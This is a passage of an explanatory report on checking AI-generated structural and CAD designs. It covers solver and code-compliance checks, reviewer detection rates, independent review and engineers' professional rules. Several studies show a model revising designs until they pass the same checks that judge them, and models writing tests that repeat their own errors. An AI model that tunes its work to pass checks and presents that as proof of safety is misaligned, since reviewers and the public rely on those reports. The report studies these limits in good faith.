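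After the repairs, 74% to 83% of the files ran, depending on the model. But about half of the files that ran, or 39% to 40% of all files, solved the wrong problem, for example because a boundary condition was wrong. The test for running was lenient, so some of these files might have failed visibly later.

A second check reduced the share of files that ran but were wrong to between 28% and 31%. A program reads the equations, boundary conditions and other settings from the generated file and compares them with a list of what the user asked for. The comparison is mechanical, but a language model writes the list from the user's request. If the model misreads a hinged support as fixed, the list and the file match and the check misses the mistake.

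Software also checks that a CAD part is a valid solid. This catches faulty geometry, but not a flaw like the loose gear in the gripper described earlier.

### Forces that balance in the wrong model

In a structure at rest, the support forces must balance the loads. Software can compare the two totals after an analysis, and a difference points to a numerical problem. But the solver calculates the support forces from the loads in the script, so the totals agree even if the script leaves out a load. The check can reveal a missing load only if the expected total comes from a source other than the script, such as the drawings. Even then, it would miss the wrong supports in the earlier beam example.

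*FEM-Bench* (2025), a test of how well language models write finite element code, lists other standard checks. A patch test checks whether a group of elements gives the exact answer to a very simple problem. A mesh convergence study divides the structure into smaller and smaller pieces to see whether the results settle. These checks show whether the software solves its equations correctly. If the model has the wrong supports, a finer mesh only brings the result closer to the exact answer for a beam with those supports.

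Checking the pattern of a result can miss an error in its size. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026) describes a simulation in which a wrong value passed because the check tested the structure of a fluid's flow but not its magnitude. Nobody identified the error until thirteen prompts later. Similarly, a beam loaded at 2 kN per metre has a moment diagram of the same shape as one loaded at 20 kN per metre, but its moments are a tenth as large.

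*Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026) measured how many errors such checks find in another field, computer models of factories. Thirty generated models built and ran but gave wrong answers. Eight further checks, such as whether the model conserved the number of items passing through the factory, flagged 16 of the 30 (53%) but missed the errors in reading the specification. The researchers already knew how the models had failed when they wrote these checks, so new errors would probably be harder to catch.

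### Limits on stress, movement and shape

After the analysis, software can compare the stresses with the material's strength and the deflections with a limit. If the loads and supports are right, this catches members that are too small. The undersized beam in the earlier example passes both checks because the calculation assumes the wrong supports. The stress check also doesn't cover buckling, which can occur at low stress.

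*Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* uses FEA to check CAD designs against 50 briefs with explicit requirements. The briefs come from a pool of 466, drawn from sources such as patents, supplier datasheets and engineering standards. A part does not have to resemble a reference design, so an unusual but adequate shape can pass. But the analysis is reliable only if the requirements specify the right loads.

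Manufacturing checks flag shapes that would be hard to make. Singh and colleagues use a minimum wall thickness of 1.0 mm, so a 1.2 mm wall passes even if the load requires 3 mm. In bending, the thinner wall would have 16% of the required strength.

Building code checks compare the calculated stresses and deflections with limits in a national standard. Suppose a designer enters a load of 2 kN per square metre for a floor that will hold library shelves and should be designed for 7. The design could pass every check, even though the shelves would put three and a half times the assumed load on the floor. To catch this error, the software would need data on what the room is for and which load the code requires there.

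### Repairing a design until it passes

*Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes the dimensions and materials of a beam, truss or frame, and OpenSees analyses the design. Fixed rules then check stress, deflection and the slenderness of bars under compression. For example, a simply supported beam may sag by no more than 1/250 of its span. The system returns failed checks to the model.

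If a design fails, the model receives a list of the violations, how far each exceeds its limit, and instructions such as making the beam deeper. It can revise the design up to ten times. A second loop then adjusts designs that pass but score poorly on measures such as safety and economy.

The researchers compared this system with three versions that had no repair loop. One used a single prompt, another a single agent with all the tools, and the third the full team of five agents. Each passed the checks in 56.8% of runs, so adding tools and agents without a repair loop made no difference. The complete system passed them in 98.6% of 440 runs.

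| Structure | Cases | Passed without repair loops | Passed with repair loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simply supported beams | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| Cantilever beams | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| Continuous beams | 9 | 55.6% | 100% |
| Trusses | 6 | 0% | 100% |
| Frames | 9 | 0% | 93.3% |

On a subset of nine cases, removing the first loop reduced the pass rate from 100% to 71.1%, while removing the second did not affect it. About six runs of the complete system failed, all because of how the frame's members were arranged. The system can resize members but cannot rearrange them. It marked these designs as failed and listed the remaining violations, so the failures were visible.

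The same checks guide the repairs and decide whether a design passes, so the 98.6% does not measure safety. Luo and colleagues have not yet had registered engineers assess the designs. Before the analysis, the software checks only that the model has nodes, at least one restrained movement, and properly applied loads. A beam modeled with fixed ends would pass these checks even if the real beam's ends could rotate.

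The system draws the structural model and asks the user to confirm it, so that the user can catch a misread span or load. In the tests, a script confirmed every drawing automatically, so the results do not show whether people would notice a mistake. The researchers also tried 33 unclear or unusual requests, such as ones with missing or conflicting values. The system handled 30 at first and all 33 after changes. These requests test whether the system asks for clarification when it should, but an AI model can also misread a clear request.

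The complete system used about 5.8% less material than the five-agent version without the loops, and the designs' average minimum safety factor fell from about 10.4 to 6.7. Removing unnecessary material is sensible if the loads and supports are right, but if they are wrong, that material might have prevented a failure.

### Requirements as executable tests

A CAD request can contain many requirements that general checks do not cover, such as where the holes go. In *Text-to-CAD Evaluation with CADTESTS*, Mallis, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn such requirements into short programs called CADTests. Each program measures the finished part and returns pass or fail. For a disk with four holes, the tests might check that the part is a single solid, that it has four round holes, and that the holes form a square.

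The researchers wrote tests for 200 objects, each with a brief and a detailed description. To improve the tests, they broke correct CAD models, for example by removing a feature, and had the language model revise any tests that missed the fault. They then tried the tests on a separate set of faulty models.

| Description | Faulty models caught before revision | Faulty models caught after revision |
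|---|---|---|
| Brief | 55.2% | 73.0% |
| Detailed | 64.1% | 78.7% |

More than a fifth of the faulty models therefore still passed. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 created both the tests and the separate faulty models, so the tests may do worse on faults that Claude would not generate. The faults were also all geometric, and none of the tests measures strength, so a table whose legs are too thin could pass them all.

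Tests can also reject correct parts. In a trial without revision, about 9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's working tests for the brief descriptions rejected the reference part. The researchers could remove these tests because they had a correct part to try them on, but an engineer with a new design usually doesn't have one.

Mallis and colleagues also let the models write and run their own tests while designing a part. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of parts that passed the researchers' tests rose from 71.5% to 81.0% for brief descriptions and from 58.0% to 62.5% for detailed ones. In one design, a test showed that two pieces meant to form a single solid were separate, and the model moved them to make them overlap.

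### Using an AI to check an AI

An engineer could have a language model look for the flaws that remain, but it may repeat the mistake that caused them. A model that wrongly uses wL²/12 for the moment in a simply supported beam may use the same formula to check the answer. Luo and colleagues cite research showing that language models are unreliable at correcting their own reasoning without outside feedback and can turn a right answer into a wrong one. GPT-6 Astra, for example, fixed some of its CAD parts but made others worse.

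*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) examines why models miss their own errors. Six models wrote code for finite element calculations and could test and revise it before submission. Of the 926 programs they submitted, 249 (27%) were wrong. For 28.5% of the wrong programs, the tests contained the same error as the code. More often, the tests covered too few situations (73.1%) or relied on general consistency checks (70.3%). Many cases had more than one of these problems.

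Language models also classified these cases. Three of them disagreed on 145 of the 249, and a fourth made the final decision, so the percentages are approximate.

The model that writes the best code is not necessarily the best at testing it. In a separate comparison where the models could not run anything, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote correct code in 87.1% of attempts, but only 49.9% of its tests accepted the correct program and rejected the faulty ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 82.4% on writing code and 82.6% on writing tests.

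Hamdi and colleagues then gave coding and testing to separate agents, using these two models. The tester received the task and a compiled version of the program, which it could run but not read, so it could not copy the coder's reasoning. The best system with separate agents had an 88.8% chance of getting three attempts in a row correct, compared with 78.8% for the best single-agent system. This suggests that separate testing helps, but the single-agent systems used different models, which may explain part of the gain.

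Using two different language models does not guarantee independent errors. In the factory study, 15 of the 30 undetected errors were the same mistake, and both language models made it. The generated model stopped two workstations for an operator's break but still counted the operator as busy, which gave a utilization of 94% instead of 88%.

An AI reviewer can also miss errors because it checks too little. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review financial briefs that each contained nine figures. The model could look up the source of any figure. Lijo told it that each lookup would take 3 minutes and a missed error would waste 10 hours. In 40 of the reviews, Lijo also told it that 3% of the briefs contained an error, when the true rate was 30%.

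The model looked up 7.2 fewer figures per brief than when it knew the true rate, and errors remained in 22.5% of the final briefs instead of none. If 12 of the 40 briefs were wrong, as the 30% rate implies, its detection rate fell from 100% to 25%. Telling the model to treat the 3% figure as unverified lowered the share of briefs with errors only to 17.5%. Lijo tested no people, so the experiment does not show how an engineer would react to a claim that a design had passed every check.

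### Combining checks and human review

A short calculation gives the share of approved designs that are still flawed. Let q be the generator's flaw rate, s the share of flawed designs that the checks remove, d the reviewer's detection rate on the rest, and f the reviewer's false rejection rate. If the checks pass every correct design, then:

Flawed share = q(1 − s)(1 − d) / [q(1 − s)(1 − d) + (1 − q)(1 − f)]

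The numerator counts flawed designs that pass both the checks and the reviewer. The denominator adds the correct designs that the reviewer approves. The table applies the formula to 1,000 hypothetical designs with q = 0.20 and f = 0.10. The checks remove three quarters of the flawed designs (s = 0.75).

| | No checks, d = 0.8 | With checks, d = 0.8 | With checks, d = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed designs that reach the reviewer | 200 | 50 | 50 |
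| Flawed designs approved | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Correct designs approved | 720 | 720 | 720 |
| Flawed share of approved designs | 5.3% | 1.4% | 4.0% |

If the reviewer's detection rate stays at 80%, the checks reduce the share of approved designs that are flawed by almost three quarters. If it falls to 40%, most of that benefit disappears. At 20%, the reviewer would approve as many flawed designs as without the checks.

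No study has measured s for structural flaws. CADTests caught 73% to 79% of faulty CAD models, but the eight factory checks caught only 53% of the errors in models that ran. Because s depends on which mistakes a generator makes, a firm cannot assume a figure from one generator applies to another.

The formula also assumes that designs never come back after failing a check. In a system like Luo and colleagues', the language model revises them until they pass. Suppose it revises all 150 rejected designs in the example and 30 of them return with a flaw that the checks cannot detect. The reviewer then receives 80 flawed designs instead of 50. With a detection rate of 80%, 1.9% of approved designs would be flawed instead of 1.4%.

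### Why the detection rate can fall

Better checks can lower the detection rate without any change in the reviewer. Suppose that 150 of the 200 flaws are simple ones, such as an undersized beam in an otherwise correct model, and the reviewer finds 90% of them. The other 50 are wrong loads or supports, and the reviewer finds half. The overall detection rate is 80%:

(0.9 × 150 + 0.5 × 50) / 200 = 160 / 200 = 0.8

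If the checks remove all 150 simple flaws, the reviewer's detection rate falls to 50% and 3.4% of approved designs are flawed. Someone who still assumed a detection rate of 80% would expect 1.4%.

The remaining flaws are also rarer, so the low-prevalence effect may lower the detection rate further. A reviewer may even have good reason to spend less time on each design. Lijo models review with the same kind of exponential formula that Kupfer and Rackwitz used for checking time. If it takes κ minutes on average to find a flaw, the chance of missing it after V minutes is e^(−V/κ). Finding a flaw costs R minutes of repairs, and missing it costs c minutes later. The review time with the lowest expected total cost is:

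V = κ ln[q(c − R) / κ]

Here q is the flaw rate among designs that reach the reviewer. At this review time, the share of reviewed designs with undetected flaws is κ / (c − R), regardless of q. A better generator therefore saves the reviewer time but does not reduce the number of missed flaws until q falls below κ / (c − R), where review costs more than it saves.

Lijo's example uses κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, which gives 5 / 590, or about 0.85%. In the example of 1,000 designs, the checks reduce the flaw rate among designs that reach the reviewer from 20% to 5.9% (50 of 850). With Lijo's values, the best review time falls from about 16 minutes to 10, and the detection rate from 96% to 86%. If the remaining flaws take twice as long to find, the best time is about 12 minutes and the detection rate is 71%.

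These times are far too short for a building, where the loss from a missed flaw can be much greater than ten hours and so justify a longer review. Lijo's formula also has the same weakness as Kupfer and Rackwitz's, because extra time does not correct a reviewer's mistaken assumption.

A firm would also need strong evidence before it stopped reviewing designs. By Lijo's calculation, it would have to check 352 designs thoroughly and find no flaws to be 95% confident that the flaw rate was below 0.85%. That result would apply only to the kind of design it had checked.

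### Why two reviewers miss the same flaws

If two reviewers each miss 20% of flaws, the share that both miss is usually higher than the 4% obtained by multiplying their rates, because flaws that one reviewer misses are usually harder for everyone. The 4% figure is right only if the second reviewer is just as likely to find a flaw that the first one missed as any other flaw. Lijo's AI reviewer caught 89% of errors in which a figure came from the wrong company, but only 44% to 67% of other kinds.

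In the example with 150 simple flaws and 50 wrong loads or supports, multiplying the overall rates predicts that both reviewers miss 8 of the 200 flaws. If their misses are independent within each group, they actually miss 14:

0.1 × 0.1 × 150 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 50 = 1.5 + 12.5 = 14

Nearly all of these flaws are wrong loads or supports. After the checks remove the simple flaws, one reviewer misses 25 of the remaining 50, and two reviewers together miss 12.5 on average. The second reviewer also adds false rejections. If each reviewer independently rejects 10% of correct designs and either can block a design, together they reject 19% of correct designs.

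The second reviewer helps even less if both reviewers rely on the same source. If both take the support conditions from the generated model and never look at the connection drawings, the second may miss the same 25 flaws as the first.

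## Review procedures and the engineer's approval

Two reviewers who both take the support conditions from the generated model can miss the same flaws, so at least one of them needs a different starting point. An engineer can estimate the result before seeing the generated one, ask a colleague to build a separate model, or compare a list of assumptions with the drawings. The evidence for these procedures in structural work comes mainly from interviews and simulations.

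### An estimate made before seeing the output

Suppose a reviewer has to approve the 6 m beam from the earlier example. Before she opens the generated calculation, she takes the span from the floor plan and works out a load of 20 kN per metre from the floor's weight and use. The connection drawing shows a few bolts that hold up the ends of the beam but let them tilt, so she uses the formula for a simply supported beam and gets a maximum bending moment of wL²/8 = 90 kNm. She makes her estimate first because people who have already seen a number tend to adjust their own estimates towards it, an effect called anchoring.

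The generated calculation gives 60 kNm, a third less than her 90 kNm. Her figure is rough, so she needs to decide beforehand how large a difference justifies a recheck. If her load could be 10% too high and her span 3% too long, her moment could be about 17% too high (1.10 × 1.03² ≈ 1.17). A limit of 20% is reasonable, and the difference here exceeds it. When she compares the inputs, the load and span agree, which leaves the supports as the remaining explanation. The ratio of 60 to 90 also matches the ratio of 8 to 12 in the two beam formulas.

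The difference between the reviewer's estimate and the design's 60 kNm is a reason to recheck the beam, not to reject it. If the drawings had shown the beam's ends welded to very stiff columns, 60 kNm might have been right and her estimate too high.

Estimating the deflection would reveal this error even more clearly, because the estimate would be five times the calculated value, which is outside any sensible tolerance.

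A tighter limit catches more errors but causes more unnecessary rechecks. The figures in the table are for an engineer who rechecks a beam only if the generated moment is below her estimate by more than the limit. The difference between the generated moment and her estimate is assumed to have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

| Limit | Correct beams rechecked | Caught if moment is a third too low | Caught if moment is 15% too low |
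|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 99% | 69% |
| 20% | 2% | 91% | 31% |
| 30% | 0.1% | 63% | 7% |

For 200 correct beams, a 10% limit would cause about 32 unnecessary rechecks, which would take eight hours at 15 minutes each. A 20% limit would cause about 5, which would take just over an hour. The estimates would take 33 hours at 10 minutes per beam, so a firm would probably make them only for the beams whose failure would do the most damage. In De Haan's simulations, a supervisor who corrected a minority of the flawed designs still prevented most failures, which gives some support for this approach.

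An estimate would still miss several kinds of flaw. If the generated calculation leaves out 3 kN per metre of partition walls, its moment is 76.5 kNm, which is 15% too low but within the 20% limit. If the client's brief gives the wrong use for the room, the reviewer and the language model may start from the same wrong load. Her estimate of the moment also does not cover the bolts, sideways buckling of the beam, or whether the wall under each end can carry 60 kN.

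The engineers Hanson interviewed had most often found errors through comparisons of this kind, but the interviews cannot show whether an estimate works better when the reviewer makes it first.

### A separate model and a list of assumptions

For a whole structure, a second engineer can build another calculation model from the drawings. *Calculation models*, guidance from the UK's Institution of Structural Engineers, discusses Category 2 and 3 checks under the UK's standard for motorways and trunk roads. These checks require separate people, processes and tools. If the designer used a language model, the checker should not use the same one or any product built on it. Many companies' tools are built on a few commercial models, so two products with different names can have the same weaknesses. Different models can also make the same mistake, as the factory study showed.

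Building a separate model can take an engineer hours or days, which may use up the time the generator saved. The two models can also differ for harmless reasons. The two engineers should therefore each write down their loads, supports and connections, and settle any differences before they compare forces.

A checklist is cheaper and can direct attention to the same assumptions. Legal 500's *Reasonable Control* (2026), an article on architectural practice, gives a hypothetical case in which an architect seals a study that cites a building code provision missing from the local edition. Nobody had the specific task of looking up the citation. A useful checklist therefore names a person for each question and a source other than the generated design:

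| Question | Source to compare with | Flaw it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Can the ends of each beam tilt? | Connection drawings | A formula for fixed ends on a simply supported beam |
| What will people use each room for? | Architect's plans and local building code | An office load on a library floor |
| What carries each column's load to the ground? | Plans of every storey | A column with nothing below it |
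| What fastens each part to the next? | Assembly drawing and parts list | A loose gear on a motor shaft |

Little evidence supports such lists in design review. Tracing the load path accounted for only five of Hanson's 87 cases and examples, although that may be because few engineers did it. A checklist can also mislead if software fills it in. In the engine shutdown experiment, more pilots followed a wrong instruction with an automated checklist than with a traditional one.

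### Prompts that force a judgement

Researchers have tested related on-screen procedures called cognitive forcing functions, which make people think about a task before they can continue. Some delay the AI's recommendation, and others ask users to justify their decision. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) cite a 2021 experiment in which Buçinca and colleagues asked people to consider why an AI's suggestion might be wrong. This reduced overreliance compared with showing only explanations, but participants found the most effective designs frustrating.

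Ghosh and colleagues then tested prompts about AI-generated plans with 214 people in the UK and the US. Each person reviewed GPT-4o's output for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or reorganizing the minutes of a council meeting. The output for each task was a plan of four to six steps and a draft that followed it. Three of the plans each contained one seeded error: a wrong step, a missing step, or irrelevant extra steps.

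Participants first rated how ready the output was for use. They then completed their group's step, rated the output again, and wrote feedback. The researchers used this feedback to judge whether participants had noticed the error.

| Group | Participants | Step before the final rating |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 60 | Click "Proceed" |
| Assumptions | 45 | Identify what the AI had assumed in at least one step of the plan |
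| What-if | 50 | Choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed |
| Both | 59 | Answer the assumptions prompt, then the what-if prompt |

The assumptions group accepted flawed output least often and the what-if group most often. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.008) but fairly small, with a Cramér's V of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. No prompted group differed significantly from the group without a prompt in how often people accepted flawed output, rejected correct output, or judged the output correctly overall. The experiment suggests that the assumptions prompt works better than the what-if prompt, but not that either works better than no prompt. With only 45 people in the assumptions group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

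People in the assumptions group changed their ratings more often than those without a prompt (p = 0.03), but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for repeated answers and personal characteristics. A changed rating also does not necessarily mean that the person noticed an error.

The paper's figures also conflict. After adjusting for participants and tasks, its appendix gives an accuracy of 33% for the assumptions group, 52% for the group without a prompt and 58% for the what-if group, which reverses the order in the main results. The appendix also gives higher accuracy on tasks with errors than on tasks without them, the opposite of the main results. Both reversals would make sense if the statistical model had predicted wrong judgements instead of right ones, but Ghosh and colleagues do not offer that explanation. Until they resolve the conflict, the advantage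 of the assumptions prompt is uncertain.

Participants rated the combination of both prompts as the most helpful, but it did not significantly reduce overreliance. An engineering firm that chose a review procedure based on its reviewers' preferences could therefore choose an ineffective one.

The experiment did not test structural design. Asking what a plan assumes is similar to asking what support conditions a beam calculation assumes, but the participants mostly reviewed ordinary prose and had no drawings or calculations to compare. GPT-4o wrote the list of possible assumptions that participants chose from, though they could add their own. In a design review, a language model that had wrongly treated the ends of a beam as fixed might leave that assumption off the list.

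### Seeded errors in a firm's own reviews

A firm can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by mixing designs with seeded errors into their normal work. If a reviewer finds 30 of 40 such errors, or 75%, the 95% confidence interval for that reviewer's detection rate is roughly 60% to 86%. The firm also needs to include designs it knows to be correct to measure false rejections.

The share of deliberately seeded errors that a reviewer catches can give a rough estimate of how many real flaws she missed. If she catches 75% of the seeded errors and also finds 12 real flaws, that would suggest there were 16 real flaws and she missed four. The estimate works only if the seeded errors are as hard to find as the real ones. Suppose the firm seeded misplaced decimal points, but the generator's typical flaw was a wrong support, which she finds only half the time. She would then have missed about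 12 real flaws.

Seeded errors might also keep reviewers more alert. Adding 100 flawed designs to a set of 1,000 raises the share with flaws from 2% to about 11%, which could weaken the low-prevalence effect. But at two hours each, the extra reviews would take 200 hours. The firm also has to keep a reliable record of the seeded designs and remove every one, because any that reached the workshop would be as dangerous as a real mistake.

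### Signing and checking

In the United States, a licensed engineer or architect puts a professional seal on final documents to take personal responsibility for them. Licensing rules require the engineer to have been in responsible charge of the work, but the seal does not show which calculations anyone checked.

NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* defines responsible charge as active involvement from conception to completion. The engineer must make the engineering decisions or supervise the people who make them. Reviewing documents after someone else has prepared them is not enough.

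North Carolina has a similar legal rule. The engineer must have authority to review, change, reject or approve both work in progress and the final work, according to *Ethics Program 2026* (2026), a training document from the state's transportation department. The state's Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors also tells engineers to keep records of an AI model's inputs and outputs in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025).

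Signing a design is different from checking it. An engineer who directed the work may be able to seal it even if nobody has repeated the analysis, while a colleague who finds every error in the finished design may have no authority to seal it because she did not direct the work. For a generated design, responsible charge probably requires the engineer to set the loads, supports and other constraints before generation, and not just someone to inspect the result. Setting them would also give the engineer an independent basis for checking the output.

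NSPE's opinion in Case 24-2 concerns an environmental engineer who used AI to draft a report and plans for changes to groundwater infrastructure. The engineer checked the report thoroughly but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client then found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features required by local regulations. The Board of Ethical Review concluded that using the AI drafting tool was acceptable in itself, but that the engineer acted unethically by failing to maintain responsible charge before sealing the documents.

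A duty to review is not evidence that review detects errors. The engineer in Case 24-2 had that duty and looked at the plans, but the client found the errors. The duty determines who is responsible for a missed error, and it may make some engineers more careful. In the cockpit study by Mosier and colleagues, however, making pilots accountable did not significantly reduce their errors.

### Which statements bind engineers

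Professional bodies agree that the person who approves the work remains responsible for it, but their statements differ in legal force. NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases* explains that the board's opinions are not legal advice, though the state licensing law that the board applied in Case 24-2 does bind engineers.

The National Council of Architectural Registration Boards (NCARB), which supports the US boards that license architects, released a position on AI in September 2024, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2025). According to Building Enclosure's *NCARB’s Issues Statement on the Use of AI in Architecture*, NCARB does not evaluate particular tools but wants any regulation to keep the architect in responsible control of work under their seal. NCARB defines responsible control as having both ultimate authority over the design decisions and the knowledge and ability to oversee them.

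The Interorganizational Council on Regulation (ICOR) consists of NCARB and three similar organizations for engineering and surveying, landscape architecture, and interior design. ICOR supports licensing boards, according to CLARB, its landscape architecture member. Legal 500 says that ICOR's AI principles call for qualified human review, and that the texts from ICOR, NCARB and NSPE do not create a single national verification method that binds architects.

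ICOR's engineering member, NCEES, adopted its own statement in 2025, calling for independent checks of AI output and clear records of methods, data and assumptions. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) shares the statement with engineers but notes that Idaho has not adopted it into law or rule.

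| Text | Main demand | Force |
|---|---|---|
| NSPE, Case 24-2 | Responsible charge and rigorous verification | Advisory ethics opinion |
| NCARB position on AI | Responsible control of all sealed work | Advice to regulators and architects |
| ICOR principles | Qualified human review | Advice to regulators |
| NCEES statement | Independent checks and clear records | Advice unless a state adopts it |
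| Institution of Structural Engineers guidance | Check by a competent human engineer | Professional guidance |
| North Carolina rule on responsible charge | Control throughout the work | Binding on engineers licensed there |

Some professional bodies also have rules for their own members. Every member of Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers must follow its code of conduct, which prohibits taking on work without the necessary competence (ICE, *What you need to know about the 2026 Code of Professional Conduct*, 2026). RICS's *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (2025), a standard for chartered surveyors and the firms that RICS regulates, has been in effect since 9 March 2026. A New Jersey bill for a model policy on licensed professionals' use of generative AI may lead to further rules (Woolston, *NJ Panel Advances Bill Creating AI Rules For Licensed Pros*,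 2026).

The Institution of Structural Engineers tells checkers to treat a language model's work like a graduate's and not to rely on a language model as an independent checker. The comparison is a sensible reminder to look closely, but it can mislead. A graduate who can analyse a complicated frame will rarely get a beam wrong when the load is directly over a support, but Llama-3.3's accuracy dipped in that case.

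The same guidance advises engineers to ask language models for methods and references but to do the calculations themselves. It bases this advice partly on an answer ChatGPT gave in June 2025 about its own reliability, which is weak evidence. The newer systems that leave the arithmetic to a solver were right in 98% to 100% of runs on simple frames. The advice to use separate tools for independent checks is better supported, because different language models can make the same mistakes.

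The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Implementing AI in structural engineering* suggests having a senior engineer review AI-generated designs. It also warns that giving AI the work graduates used to do may leave younger engineers with weaker skills. A firm could then have fewer people able to do the senior review.

In *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI*, written for the European engineering federation Engineers Europe, Cortis, Edman and colleagues (2026) try to limit the effort of reviewing by matching the checks to the risk. They recommend a basic review for formatting or non-critical summaries, but formal verification and independent review when AI influences design decisions or safety-critical elements. They also distinguish verification, which checks whether an output is correct, from validation, which checks whether it suits its purpose. The arithmetic for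 the undersized beam would pass verification, but the calculation would fail validation because the real beam has different supports.

### Parts that nobody has to approve

Someone can ask a language model for a shelf bracket, print it at home and hang it on the wall without anyone reviewing it. The rules on engineers' seals apply to licensed professional work, and many US states let manufacturers' own engineers design products without a licence. A company may still review such parts and may be liable for defective ones. But a workshop that receives only a CAD file usually doesn't know what load the part will carry, so it can check whether it can make the part but not whether the part is strong enough.

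Unlike buildings, small parts are cheap to test before use. Suppose a steel bracket has the same fault as the earlier beam, which leaves it with two thirds of the required strength. At its full design load, the stress just reaches the steel's limit of 240 N/mm². A test load 25% higher would bend it permanently, while the stress in a correct bracket would reach only 200 N/mm², so the tester could detect the fault without knowing which formula was wrong.

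The test load still has to be realistic. If a 30 kg child swings 60 degrees to each side, the total pull on the ropes at the lowest point is twice the child's weight:

T = mg(3 − 2 cos 60°) = 2mg

Here m is the child's mass and g is gravitational acceleration. A printed hook that holds a still 30 kg weight may therefore break when the child starts to swing. Even a hook that holds 60 kg for a minute may crack after thousands of swings or slowly stretch if the plastic gets warm in the sun.
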